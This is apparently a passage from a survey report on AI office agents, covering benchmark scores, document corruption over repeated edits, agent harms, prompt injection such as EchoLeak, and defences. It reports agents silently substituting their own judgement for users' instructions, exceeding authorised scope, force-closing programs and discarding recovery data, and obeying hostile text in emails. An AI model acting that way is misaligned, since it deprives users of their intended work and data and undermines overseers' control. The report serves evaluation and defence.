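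| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 65.7% | August release, offline tasks | Not given | OpenAI, best reasoning setting |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release | Not given | Meta |

Steel's tracker has no OSWorld 2.0 score for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models differently, so the table does not show that Fable 5.1 is 5.3 points better than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic used all the tasks, with fixes to their set-up and grading that it had reported to the benchmark's researchers. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, which may be easier or harder than the rest. OpenAI reported Astra's best result across reasoning settings, while Anthropic averaged five runs at the maximum setting. Anthropic also gave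 Fable 5.1 zero on tasks where its safeguards intervened, which may have lowered its score.

Opus 5 appears in both comparisons, which roughly links the results for Fable 5.1 and Astra. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 2.5 points on Anthropic's version of the tasks, and Astra beat it by 2.4 points on the offline tasks, which suggests that Fable 5.1 and Astra are about equal. This evidence is weak, though, because Opus 5 may be relatively better on one set of tasks than on the other.

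Test conditions also make a large difference to Opus 5's score. Its partial score was 70.6% in an earlier Anthropic test that used the same grader and number of runs but different task files. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark, got 68.3% in a run quoted by Steel's tracker and lists 77.7% on its own leaderboard. Opus 5's scores therefore span more than nine points, while Fable 5.1 and Astra are 5.3 points apart.

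Snorkel's higher result, 44.33% strict completion, may not cover every task. No whole number of passes in a single run of 108 tasks gives that percentage, but 43 passes out of 97 does. If some tasks were left out, that could explain part of the difference between Snorkel's two figures.

The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. In Steel's tracker, Simular's agent Sai has a partial score of 73.0% and a strict completion rate of 28.3%. Muse Spark 1.3 has a lower partial score but completes more tasks. Steel and Yutori rank systems by partial score, while Epoch AI uses strict completion for its chart.

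The improvement since June is still too large for changes in testing to fully explain. An earlier comparison by Anthropic, also listed by Steel, put Opus 4.8 at 55.7% and Opus 5 at 70.6%, a gain of about 15 points. Opus 5's score rose only about five points with the later changes to the tasks and grading. But even at 41.7%, Fable 5.1 leaves something wrong or missing in more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic doesn't show how its success varies with task length.

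### What related benchmarks add

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) also uses long professional tasks, but the screen is only one of the agent's tools. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that only 34% of the public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* name graphical software as the main tool. The rest rely mainly on other tools, such as code, files and web services. This is closer to how many office agents now work, and it makes the benchmark a better test of whether an agent can deliver finished work than of whether it can operate a particular program.

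In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on this benchmark, Claude Opus 5 55.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6%. For the newest models, Snorkel AI lists pass rates on version 1.1 of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9% for Fable 5.2 and 46.7% for Qwen 4. The two sets of results come from different versions of the test, so the lower numbers don't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse than its predecessor.

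Other benchmarks focus more narrowly on office work that crosses programs. *OfficeBench* (2024) was an early test of agents that had to switch between office applications to complete one request. The tasks in *OdysseyBench* (2025) involve Word, Excel, PDF files, email and calendars, and they also require the agent to find the details it needs in a long record of earlier conversations. For example, a user might have mentioned a client's preferred report format days before asking for the report. In OSWorld 2.0, information can also arrive after the agent has started.

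*WindowsWorld* (2026) tests screen-based agents on professional work across several Windows applications. It complements OSWorld 2.0, which runs on Linux and uses LibreOffice and WPS for its office tasks. WindowsWorld also focuses on the process, whereas OSWorld 2.0 bases its main score only on the final state.

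## Do documents survive repeated editing?

The tests above score a file once, after a single task. In an office, the same budget or report may go through dozens of edits, and an early mistake can stay in the file through all the later ones. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much of a document survives 20 edits by an AI model. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The three best models scored about 75% on average, where 100% means that the content is intact.

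### One round trip with a ledger

To check 20 edits in the usual way, someone would have to prepare a correct version of the document after each one. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every edit with its inverse, so that a perfect editor would end up with the original document. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A round trip with it goes like this:

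1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

Here is an invented example with four entries:

```
Original                          After the round trip
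03 May  Travel  Train   48.20     03 May  Travel  Train   48.20
04 May  Food    Pizza   61.00     04 May  Food    Pizza   16.00
09 May  Travel  Bus     12.50     11 May  Food    Snacks  20.00
11 May  Food    Snacks  20.00
```

The model has lost the bus fare and changed the price of the pizza. The score for this is

```
RS@k = sim(original, version after k/2 round trips)
```

where *k* is the number of interactions and `sim` is a similarity between 0 and 1. Each field has its own program for calculating it. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients (40% of the score), the steps (40%) and the tips (20%). Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g costs nothing, but writing 800 g lowers the score a lot. The researchers also required that removing a quarter of a document's entries lower the score by at least a quarter. The invented ledger would therefore score at most 75% because of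 the missing bus fare, and less because of the pizza.

A full run chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions, each starting from the previous one's output. The edits rotate between round trips, and for the ledger they also include converting the amounts to euros and splitting the entries by recipient.

A model that returned every file unchanged would get a perfect score. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 edits. It judged that the models had at least partly carried out 93.8% of them, and had done only part of the edit in 16.7% of cases. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

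### What the models kept

The table shows scores for six of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The 19 models averaged about 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but nearly 16 points apart after ten, so a short test can't reliably show how a model will do over a long series of edits.

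Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field in which most models met it (17 of the 19). In a separate analysis of single round trips, GPT-5.2 did better on repetitive, structured documents than on ordinary prose, and slightly worse on edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, than on local edits.

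### Why steady loss is the wrong picture

A loss of 25% over 20 interactions is what a small, constant loss would produce. If each interaction destroyed 1.4% of what was left, the document would keep 0.986²⁰ ≈ 75% of its content. The average of the three best models follows this pattern only loosely:

| | After 2 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady loss of 1.4% | 97% | 87% | 75% |
| Average of the three best models | 95% | 82% | 75% |

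The models' scores fell faster at the start than later on. A steady loss of 1.4% per interaction would leave only 24% after 100 interactions, but GPT-5.4 still scored 58.7%. One likely reason is that each document has only five to ten different edits, so later rounds repeat earlier ones. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% after a single edit was repeated ten times, compared with 66.9% after a mixture of edits. Real office work is probably closer to the mixture.

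The averages also hide what happens to individual documents. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused most of the damage:

| Model | Runs with a critical failure | Share of all losses | Points lost to critical failures per affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 86.3% | about 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.7% | 86.1% | about 54 |
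| GPT-5.4 | 55.2% | 80.9% | about 48 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages and slightly overstates the final damage, because a score sometimes recovers in a later round. Few documents are likely to have lost exactly a quarter of their content, since roughly half went through 20 interactions without a critical failure and the rest lost about half their score.

A user who finds nothing wrong in the first few edits still has little assurance about later ones. Only 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, but more than half had one by the tenth.

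The researchers also counted entries to separate missing content from wrong content. If 95 of a ledger's 100 entries come back and the score is 80%, they attribute 5 points to deletion and the other 15 to corruption. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the loss with GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Checking only the number of entries would therefore catch much of the damage by the two GPT models but miss most of the damage by the two Claude models.

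### Longer documents, extra files and basic tools

The main tests used documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. The model also received distractor files, which are on a related topic but not needed for the edit. For the ledger, these included the organisation's expense policy. Laban and colleagues varied these conditions with GPT-5.4:

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
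|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Without distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With basic tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

Removing the distractor files made almost no difference after one round trip but raised scores by six points after ten. The effect of document size also grew with more editing. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered scores by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. The size comparison used only five documents at each length and no distractor files, so the last two rows aren't directly comparable with the first.

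In the main test, the models had no tools and had to write out the modified files. In the tool test, they could read, write and delete files and run Python. All four models tested with tools scored lower than they did without them, by an average of about six points. This is more surprising than the result without tools, since a script can move a ledger entry without retyping it. GPT-5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits and wrote files by hand for 49%.

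The harness's file-writing tool overwrote the entire file, and there was no command for replacing a single passage, which is a standard feature of many coding agents. The test therefore shows that basic tools didn't help these models, but not how an agent with better editing tools would do.

### The researchers' clarification

The paper's title led to a debate about whether AI models are fit for office work. Microsoft responded in May 2026 with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of one way of working, in which a person hands over a series of edits and checks little in between. The test doesn't measure whether the model completed each task well or whether the user was satisfied. The note gives a loss of 19–34% for strong models and an average loss of under 1% for Python files.

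Microsoft also points out that the harness was simple and that production systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. This is plausible, but the note includes no measurements of such systems. It is therefore unclear whether Copilot or Claude Cowork would preserve nearly all of a document's content over 20 edits or still occasionally fail severely.

In a commentary also titled *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, one reader calls the benchmark's assumption that edits can be reversed a strong one that may not hold for real research work, and wants to see the tool result repeated with other harnesses. Much office editing is irreversible too. Nobody can recover a ten-page report from its one-page summary, so the benchmark can't test whether a model summarises accurately. Its score also covers both an edit and its inverse, so it doesn't show which of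 them caused an error.

### How far this applies to Word and Excel

DELEGATE-52 contains no Word, Excel or PowerPoint files. Its designers wanted specialised formats that a model can read as plain text, and deliberately left out generic office documents. Spreadsheets are one of the 52 fields, but the model handles them as text too.

Retyping, the main cause of damage, is probably less of a problem in Office files. A model that retypes a long table can alter any figure in it, but the python-docx script shown earlier changes one paragraph's style, and the library saves the other paragraphs as they were. Twenty such edits wouldn't gradually corrupt the text. For small, local changes, a 25% loss is therefore likely to be far too pessimistic an estimate. The result is more relevant when an agent rewrites long sections, rebuilds a report from extracted text or reorganises a workbook by typing the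 data back in.

Office files also contain features that plain text lacks, such as formulas and hidden sheets, and agents damage these even in single edits. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, gave three agent products 170 editing tasks and checked both the requested change and the rest of the file. On 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change correctly, but in eight workbooks a hidden sheet became visible. Another product, WorkBuddy, reportedly replaced an `AVERAGE` formula with a fixed number. In a contract, it changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance and dropped the condition that the invoice must be compliant.

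On the 70 medium tasks, 49 of Codex's results met every requirement for the requested change, but five of those 49 (about 10%) failed a check on the rest of the file. Ding and colleagues found a similar rate for Opus 4.6 in Word when it had to choose the formatting itself. Common faults among the agents in their study included altered text and formatting that spread to unrelated objects.

If each edit had an independent 10% chance of making an unrequested change, only about 12% of documents would have no such changes after 20 edits (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). This is a rough illustration. Errors may cluster in certain files, and a visible sheet is much less serious than a missing contract term. Wu and Wu's checker also rejects some correct work. It failed a correct chart value of 20.075477 million megawatt-hours because the reference file had rounded it to 20.0755.

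Some damage doesn't build up over repeated edits. If openpyxl drops a workbook's unsupported shapes the first time it saves the file, later saves can't remove any more of them. The damage is worse when an agent replaces a formula with a number, because the number becomes more out of date with every later edit to the formula's inputs.

### Newer models

The models tested in DELEGATE-52 date from March 2026 or earlier. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% (GPT-4o) to 71.5% (GPT-5.4) in 16 months, so current models probably preserve more of a document.

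Agents may also change documents because the model substitutes its own judgement for the user's. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instruction without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model admitted in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

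These were single requests, and a model that softens a new clause may still copy an existing one accurately. But in a contract that goes through many drafts, the next edit would start from the softened clause.

### Ways to protect a document

The simplest protection is to stop the model from retyping text that should stay the same. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes a tool that takes an old passage and its replacement and swaps them. To correct the pizza in the example, the model would supply `Pizza 16.00` and `Pizza 61.00` and leave the other entries alone. According to Southbridge Research's *File Editing AI Assisted Code Modification*, Claude Code makes five checks before it applies such an edit:

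- The agent has read the file.
- The file hasn't changed since then.
- The old passage exists.
- It occurs the expected number of times.
- The edit actually changes something.

Neither description includes a measurement of how much damage this prevents. The tool is also designed for plain text, so to make an equally narrow change in a Word file, the agent needs a library or Word's own commands.

Splitting a ledger requires another approach, because every entry has to move. The model could assign a category to each entry number and let a script move the rows, without writing out the amounts itself. GPT-5.4 could have done this with the Python tool in DELEGATE-52, so an agent may need to be told explicitly to do so.

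A narrow edit can also leave the rest of a document out of date. In one of Wu and Wu's tasks, WorkBuddy changed a rule so that flights at least 15 minutes late counted as delayed, but a flight exactly 15 minutes late was still listed as on time elsewhere in the report. *LEDGER* (2026) tries to avoid this by mapping which sections depend on each other and retrieving the relevant ones for each edit. Its tests include 160 cases with three to five dependent edits each, far fewer than the 20 interactions in DELEGATE-52.

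Tracked changes let a person review each edit, but they can confuse the next agent. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) examined 28 recorded revisions in Word files. Conversion to plain text lost the revised value in 16 cases and kept only the outdated value in three. It is therefore safer to accept or reject all the changes before asking for another round of edits. An agent can do this too if it has a suitable tool. In an example from *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026), an agent without one used a dozen calls to rebuild the XML and at one point produced comments that wouldn't parse. With a tool for tracked changes, an agent accepted eight changes and rejected six in one call.

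Comparing versions can catch changes that nobody recorded. For a ledger, a script can check that the number of entries and the total are the same before and after a split. This would catch both errors in the invented example, but it would miss two amounts that had swapped places. A line-by-line comparison would also find the swap. Wu and Wu tested their checker on 50 files that each contained a correct edit and one unrelated change, and it rejected all 50.

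Asking another model whether two versions match is less reliable than using specialised programs. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how similar pairs of documents were. For pairs of similar length, its ratings correlated only 0.47 with the programs' scores. Language models tended to give high ratings to documents that looked alike but contained important errors.

The EditPPT study is the best evidence that such protections work in Office files. It used separate agents to choose and edit objects, which greatly reduced unwanted changes to slides. That test also used single requests, so it doesn't show how the system would perform after 20 edits.

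Because the worst failures are rare and sudden, it makes sense to compare versions after every edit and to restore the last good copy instead of asking for repairs. In OfficeEval, repairs damaged some documents. Each comparison should also include the original, because an error missed in one check will be in both versions compared at the next.

Agents' own notes have a similar problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which useful notes became faulty as models kept updating them, and recommends keeping the raw record and making summaries separately. The same approach would suit a monthly report, with the agent building each edition from the source figures and a clean template so that an error in March's text doesn't carry over into April's.

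## What harm can an agent do while completing a task?

An agent can finish the job a user gave it and still publish a password or destroy unsaved work. The harm can come from the agent's mistakes, from hostile text in the material it reads, or from a user with harmful aims.

| Source of harm | Office example |
|---|---|
| The agent's carelessness | A user asks the agent to share an agenda with colleagues. The agent sends the whole document, including the user's private notes. |
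| Hostile text | A user asks for a summary of the day's email. One message contains text that tells the agent to find confidential figures and pass them on. |
| A harmful user | An employee asks the agent to change the dates on some invoices before an audit. |

The OS-Harm benchmark (Kuntz and colleagues, 2025) covers all three sources. According to *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025), it uses a language model to judge each trajectory because fixed rules can't anticipate everything an agent might do. *Just Do It!?* considers the benchmark's coverage of carelessness narrow, since it includes only occasional mistakes caused by limited ability or faulty reasoning.

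### Careless agents in OSWorld 2.0

Many of an agent's errors are not safety problems. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) separates simple failures of ability from cases in which an agent works towards a harmful result even though neither the instruction nor the material is hostile. An agent does harm if it makes a confidential folder public so that one colleague can open one file, but not if it simply can't find the Share button.

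The safety checks in *OSWORLD 2.0* cover only some of its tasks. They look for eight problems, including leaked passwords, damaged documents, a full disk and weakened security settings. The paper describes individual cases but doesn't give an overall failure rate.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to complete a healthcare programming project and upload it to GitLab, a site for sharing code. The project contained a fake secret key, planted by the researchers:

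1. At step 36, the agent opened a settings file with login details in it. It noted that they were "not relevant" and went on.
2. At step 56, it read a program file that contained the key. It used the file to work out how the project ran.
3. At step 391, it checked the list of uploaded files, which included the one with the key, and took the list as proof that the upload was complete.

The agent earned full marks for the task, and only the separate safety check found the key. A similar mistake in Office would be sending a client a workbook with the database password still in one of its data connections.

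Another agent found that its machine had only about 398 MB of free space but still downloaded 372 MB of audio files for a mixing task. The disk filled up, which can crash the system.

In the third case, GPT-5.5 had to make a spinning 3D logo and put it on a LibreOffice slide. When LibreOffice became hard to control, the agent forced it to close at five separate steps. The command it used closes every LibreOffice window, so on a user's computer it could also have closed an unsaved letter or budget. When LibreOffice then offered to recover the presentation, the agent clicked Discard and confirmed its choice in a confirmation prompt. The agent earned 75% of the credit for the task.

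Both warnings were there to make a person stop and think. They gave no protection here, because the agent was the one answering them.

### Going around the visible interface

The researchers also examined all 216 trajectories of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (108 tasks each) for unsafe methods. In 72 (33%), the agent bypassed the visible interface. In 30 (14%), it read data that the application normally hides from users. One trajectory can appear in several rows of the table.

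| Behaviour, out of 108 tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Went around the interface in any way | 27 | 45 |
| Changed the system's set-up | 6 | 35 |
| Forced programs to close | 11 | 12 |
| Changed an application's internal data | 6 | 1 |
| Used a website's hidden commands | 6 | 3 |
| Reused a login session | 7 | 5 |
| Read hidden application data | 16 | 14 |

Opus has the higher total almost entirely because it changed the system's set-up so often. This is a little surprising, since Opus relied on the screen more than GPT-5.5 did for the work itself. Both models also used forced closures in about one task in ten.

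The paper doesn't report how many of these trajectories harmed anything, so the 33% isn't a rate of damage. GPT-5.5 got full marks for the hotel booking described earlier, but the researchers object that it used the user's login to bypass the site's buttons. On a real site, those buttons might be where the user sees the cancellation terms.

Many people would also be happy for an agent to edit a workbook with a script instead of using the menus. This becomes a problem when the script bypasses a rule that the interface enforces, as with the protected row in the purchase-order workbook.

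### Goals that an agent should question

The agents in these cases kept going when a careful assistant would have stopped to ask. Shayegani and colleagues call this blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks, 30 for each of three problems, and uses the same kind of Linux desktop as OSWorld. The percentages are averages for nine models.

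| Problem with the task | Example | Pursued the goal blindly | Fully carried out the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context makes it harmful | Sharing an agenda that contains private notes | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | Running "the script" that tidies a folder that has two scripts, when a wrong guess deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| The goal is contradictory or impossible | Protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
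| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The last group has the highest rate of blind pursuit but the lowest rate of completion, because nearly half of its tasks can't be done.

Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of blind pursuit, at 63.3%. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, pursued the goal blindly in more than 84% of the tasks but carried out the harmful action in only about a fifth. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that these models were too weak to do much damage, not that they were safer. If that is right, a more capable agent with the same tendency would be more dangerous.

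The 80.8% figure is a poor guide to everyday office work, because the researchers wrote the tasks to provoke this behaviour and revised them until they reliably did. The models tested are also more than a year old. The judge was fairly accurate, matching people's judgements on 93.75% of 48 sampled trajectories, but all 48 came from one model.

The models' written reasoning is perhaps more informative than the rates, because it shows that an agent can recognise a risk and still go ahead. In the file-access task, o4-mini wrote that full access for everyone was insecure and that access for the owner alone would be safer, then typed the command that gave everyone full access. In another task, which was to set aside 20,000 GB on a 54 GB disk, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that this was unsafe and unrealistic but decided to continue because the user had asked for it.

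### Why a document can act as an instruction

A prompt injection is text in a document, email or web page that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. It works because the application joins the document and the user's request into one body of text, and the language model may then mistake part of the document for a legitimate instruction (Microsoft, 2025).

Word displays the sentence "delete this file" like any other text, but a language model may act on it. Models have learned to follow instructions written in ordinary sentences, and they have no completely reliable way to tell who wrote each one.

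The attacker only has to put the text where the agent will read it, for example in an email or a shared document, and doesn't need to use the agent or get into the victim's account. The text needs no special file format, and the person who opens the document may not be able to see it.

The damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only summarises might give a misleading summary. One that can send email might forward confidential files, or send harmful links that recipients trust because they come from a colleague's account.

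Hostile text can also have a delayed effect. Microsoft describes an imaginary finance chief who asks an AI assistant to compare suppliers of cloud computing. The assistant strongly recommends one company, and the firm signs a contract worth millions. Weeks earlier, the finance chief had clicked a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, which skewed the assistant's later advice. No confidential data leaves the firm, so a safeguard that checks only for leaks would miss the manipulation.

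### EchoLeak and its repair

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, an attacker only had to send the victim an email. Copilot read it in the background, followed the instructions hidden in it, collected sensitive data from internal files and concealed where the instructions had come from. Goldman calls EchoLeak the first known attack on an AI agent that didn't require the victim to click on anything.

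The repair took about five months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May, and Aim waited until the flaw was fully fixed before publishing its findings on 11 June. The public record of the flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

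The repair closed one route into Copilot but left the underlying weakness in place. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that agents process trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process" and that a lasting fix would need either a new design or added controls around each agent.

Email is still an obvious route for prompt injection. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that Microsoft's search system indexes the text of a message, including hidden text, and makes it available to Copilot. Microsoft's email security service can now block some messages that contain prompt injections before Copilot reads them.

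### How often hostile text still works

AI developers now publish some success rates for these attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The first three rows below come from VentureBeat's account of the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The rest come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which covers Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5.

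| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Working through the screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Working through the screen, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by Gray Swan, a security firm, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
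| Claude Fable 5 | Same Gray Swan test | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same Gray Swan test | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The fairest comparison is between the Gray Swan results, where the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The 57.1% rate from February can't be compared directly with the 2.0% rate from July because the tests and the number of attempts differ.

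Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but was often vulnerable when it worked through the screen. An attacker can also send more than one email, so the success rate over repeated attempts matters. That rate was still below 79% after 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 86% after only ten (1 − 0.822¹⁰ ≈ 0.86), so attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

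Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is encouraging but doesn't prove that Opus 5 is immune. If the scenarios were independent, a true attack success rate of about 2.3% would produce no successes about 5% of the time (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The scenarios involved a browser, and Anthropic's claim of near-immunity applies to its own software, so a company that runs the same model in a different harness, on Word files from strangers, can't assume the same result.

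TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate when attacks came directly through the chat, but more successful attacks through tools and outside content. An office agent receives most of its material through tools and outside content. All these results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Users with harmful aims

Protection against a harmful user depends largely on the model refusing and on the employer's ordinary controls. Asking the user to approve each action doesn't help, because this user would approve the harmful ones. Refusing is difficult when a request looks routine. Correcting the dates on invoices, for example, is normal office work, and the invoices may not show whether the old dates were wrong.

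Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. But in single-message tests, it gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than they did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly harder than GPT-5.6 Sol to persuade to break its rules, including during long tasks. These results and claims don't show how often the models would help with something like the invoices.

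Checking only the user's instruction can miss harmful content in the files an agent uses. In one BLIND-ACT task, the agent is told to copy the contents of a text file into a comment on someone's post, and the file contains a death threat. Shayegani and colleagues say an agent would refuse if the threat were in the instruction, but agents posted it when it was in the file.

### OpenAI's test of authorised scope

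In response to an incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI designed a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is very difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48.2% of cases when run without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

This was a cybersecurity test with no office work. The model had to exploit software flaws and could also attack a target that was off limits. The closest office equivalent might be an agent that can't open a locked workbook and searches a colleague's email for the password.

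The test also doesn't cover harm within the permitted scope. For example, an agent with permission to edit a folder can overwrite the wrong contract in it. The test doesn't measure whether hostile text can mislead the model either.

A second OpenAI test is closer to office work because it consists of computer-use tasks. The table shows how often each model caused a harmful outcome with and without Auto-review, Codex's automatic check.

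| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

OpenAI selected tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour, so everyday rates should be lower. For the comparison without Auto-review, it ran all the models in a simple harness that never asked the user for confirmation. The Claude figures therefore don't show how often Claude Cowork would cause harm when it asks before each action. OpenAI also designed the test and came first in it, and an outside test might rank the models differently.

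### What the defences achieve

Microsoft distinguishes defences that make harm less likely from those that rule out a particular kind of harm. Extra instructions, automatic reviewers and filters for hostile text belong to the first group, and some of them have measured effects:

| Defence | What the test counted | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to pause and reflect before each step | Claude Opus 4 pursuing a goal blindly | 63.3% | 21.1% |
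| The same instruction | GPT-4.1 pursuing a goal blindly | 84.4% | 44.4% |
| Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol causing a harmful outcome | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Anthropic's safeguards against hostile text | An attack on Opus 4.6 succeeding within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The instruction to reflect is easy to add, but GPT-4.1 still pursued nearly half of the goals blindly with it. Auto-review removed about 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's harmful outcomes. It made less difference to Astra, which caused few harmful outcomes without it. OpenAI also monitors the reasoning and actions of its newest models, but when it asked the models to evade monitoring, it found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

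Microsoft marks outside text so that a model can more easily tell it from the user's request, and tries to detect attacks before the model acts on them. It also blocks known ways of sending data out, such as certain untrusted links, so that an attack it misses can do less damage.

**Narrow file permissions** belong to the second group. An agent that has no access to the payroll folder can't leak it, however convincing the hostile text is. Microsoft notes that these attacks rely on the agent having the same access as the user. A simple precaution is to copy the files needed for a job into a new folder and give the agent access only to that folder. This wouldn't have protected the private notes in the agenda, because they were in the file the agent had to use. It also limits what the agent can do, since many of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 require searching email, chat and old records.

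**An isolated machine** limits damage to the computer itself. In the BLIND-ACT task with the 54 GB disk, some agents turned to terminal commands after failing in the visible interface, and sometimes left the machine unable to start, but it was a virtual machine, so no one lost a working computer. The agent that published the key was also working on a test machine, but isolation doesn't prevent leaks if the machine can still reach the user's accounts.

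**Approval before sending or deleting** lets the user prevent an irreversible mistake. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft says this can be very effective against leaks and unintended actions but makes the product less convenient. It doesn't give figures for either effect.

Approvals quickly become inconvenient if the agent asks about every action. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task in OSWorld 2.0. At five seconds each, approving them all would take about 27 minutes, and most of the requests would be for harmless clicks. If one of those actions would send a confidential file, and the user has grown tired of clicking and reads only one request in ten, the user would have a 90% chance of approving it without reading it, and the approvals would mostly add delay.

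It therefore makes sense for the agent to ask the user only about actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending, sharing, publishing or deleting. The request should also show what is about to happen. A user who sees only "Send agenda.docx to 12 people?" could approve it without knowing that page 3 contains private notes. When a program warns of lost data, as LibreOffice did, the harness should pass the warning to the user and not let the agent answer it.

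Undo works well for document edits, but only if somebody notices the problem. It can't recall a sent email or make a published key secret again, so the key's owner has to replace it. An agent can also discard recovery data, as GPT-5.5 did in LibreOffice, so backups should be kept where the agent can't change or delete them.

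## How fast and how costly are agents compared with people?

The fastest agents now do short desktop tasks about as quickly as people, for less than a dollar per task. They finish tasks that take a person an hour or more much sooner, but most of their results have something wrong with them. The full cost therefore includes failed attempts and the time someone spends checking the results.

### Timing agents under the same conditions

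Agents' reported times are hard to compare because developers use different machines, networks and harnesses. *cua-speedrun*, from Carnegie Mellon University, runs every agent on the same kind of virtual machine. It times each run from when the agent receives the instruction until the agent finishes or reaches a limit, and it counts only model charges as cost.

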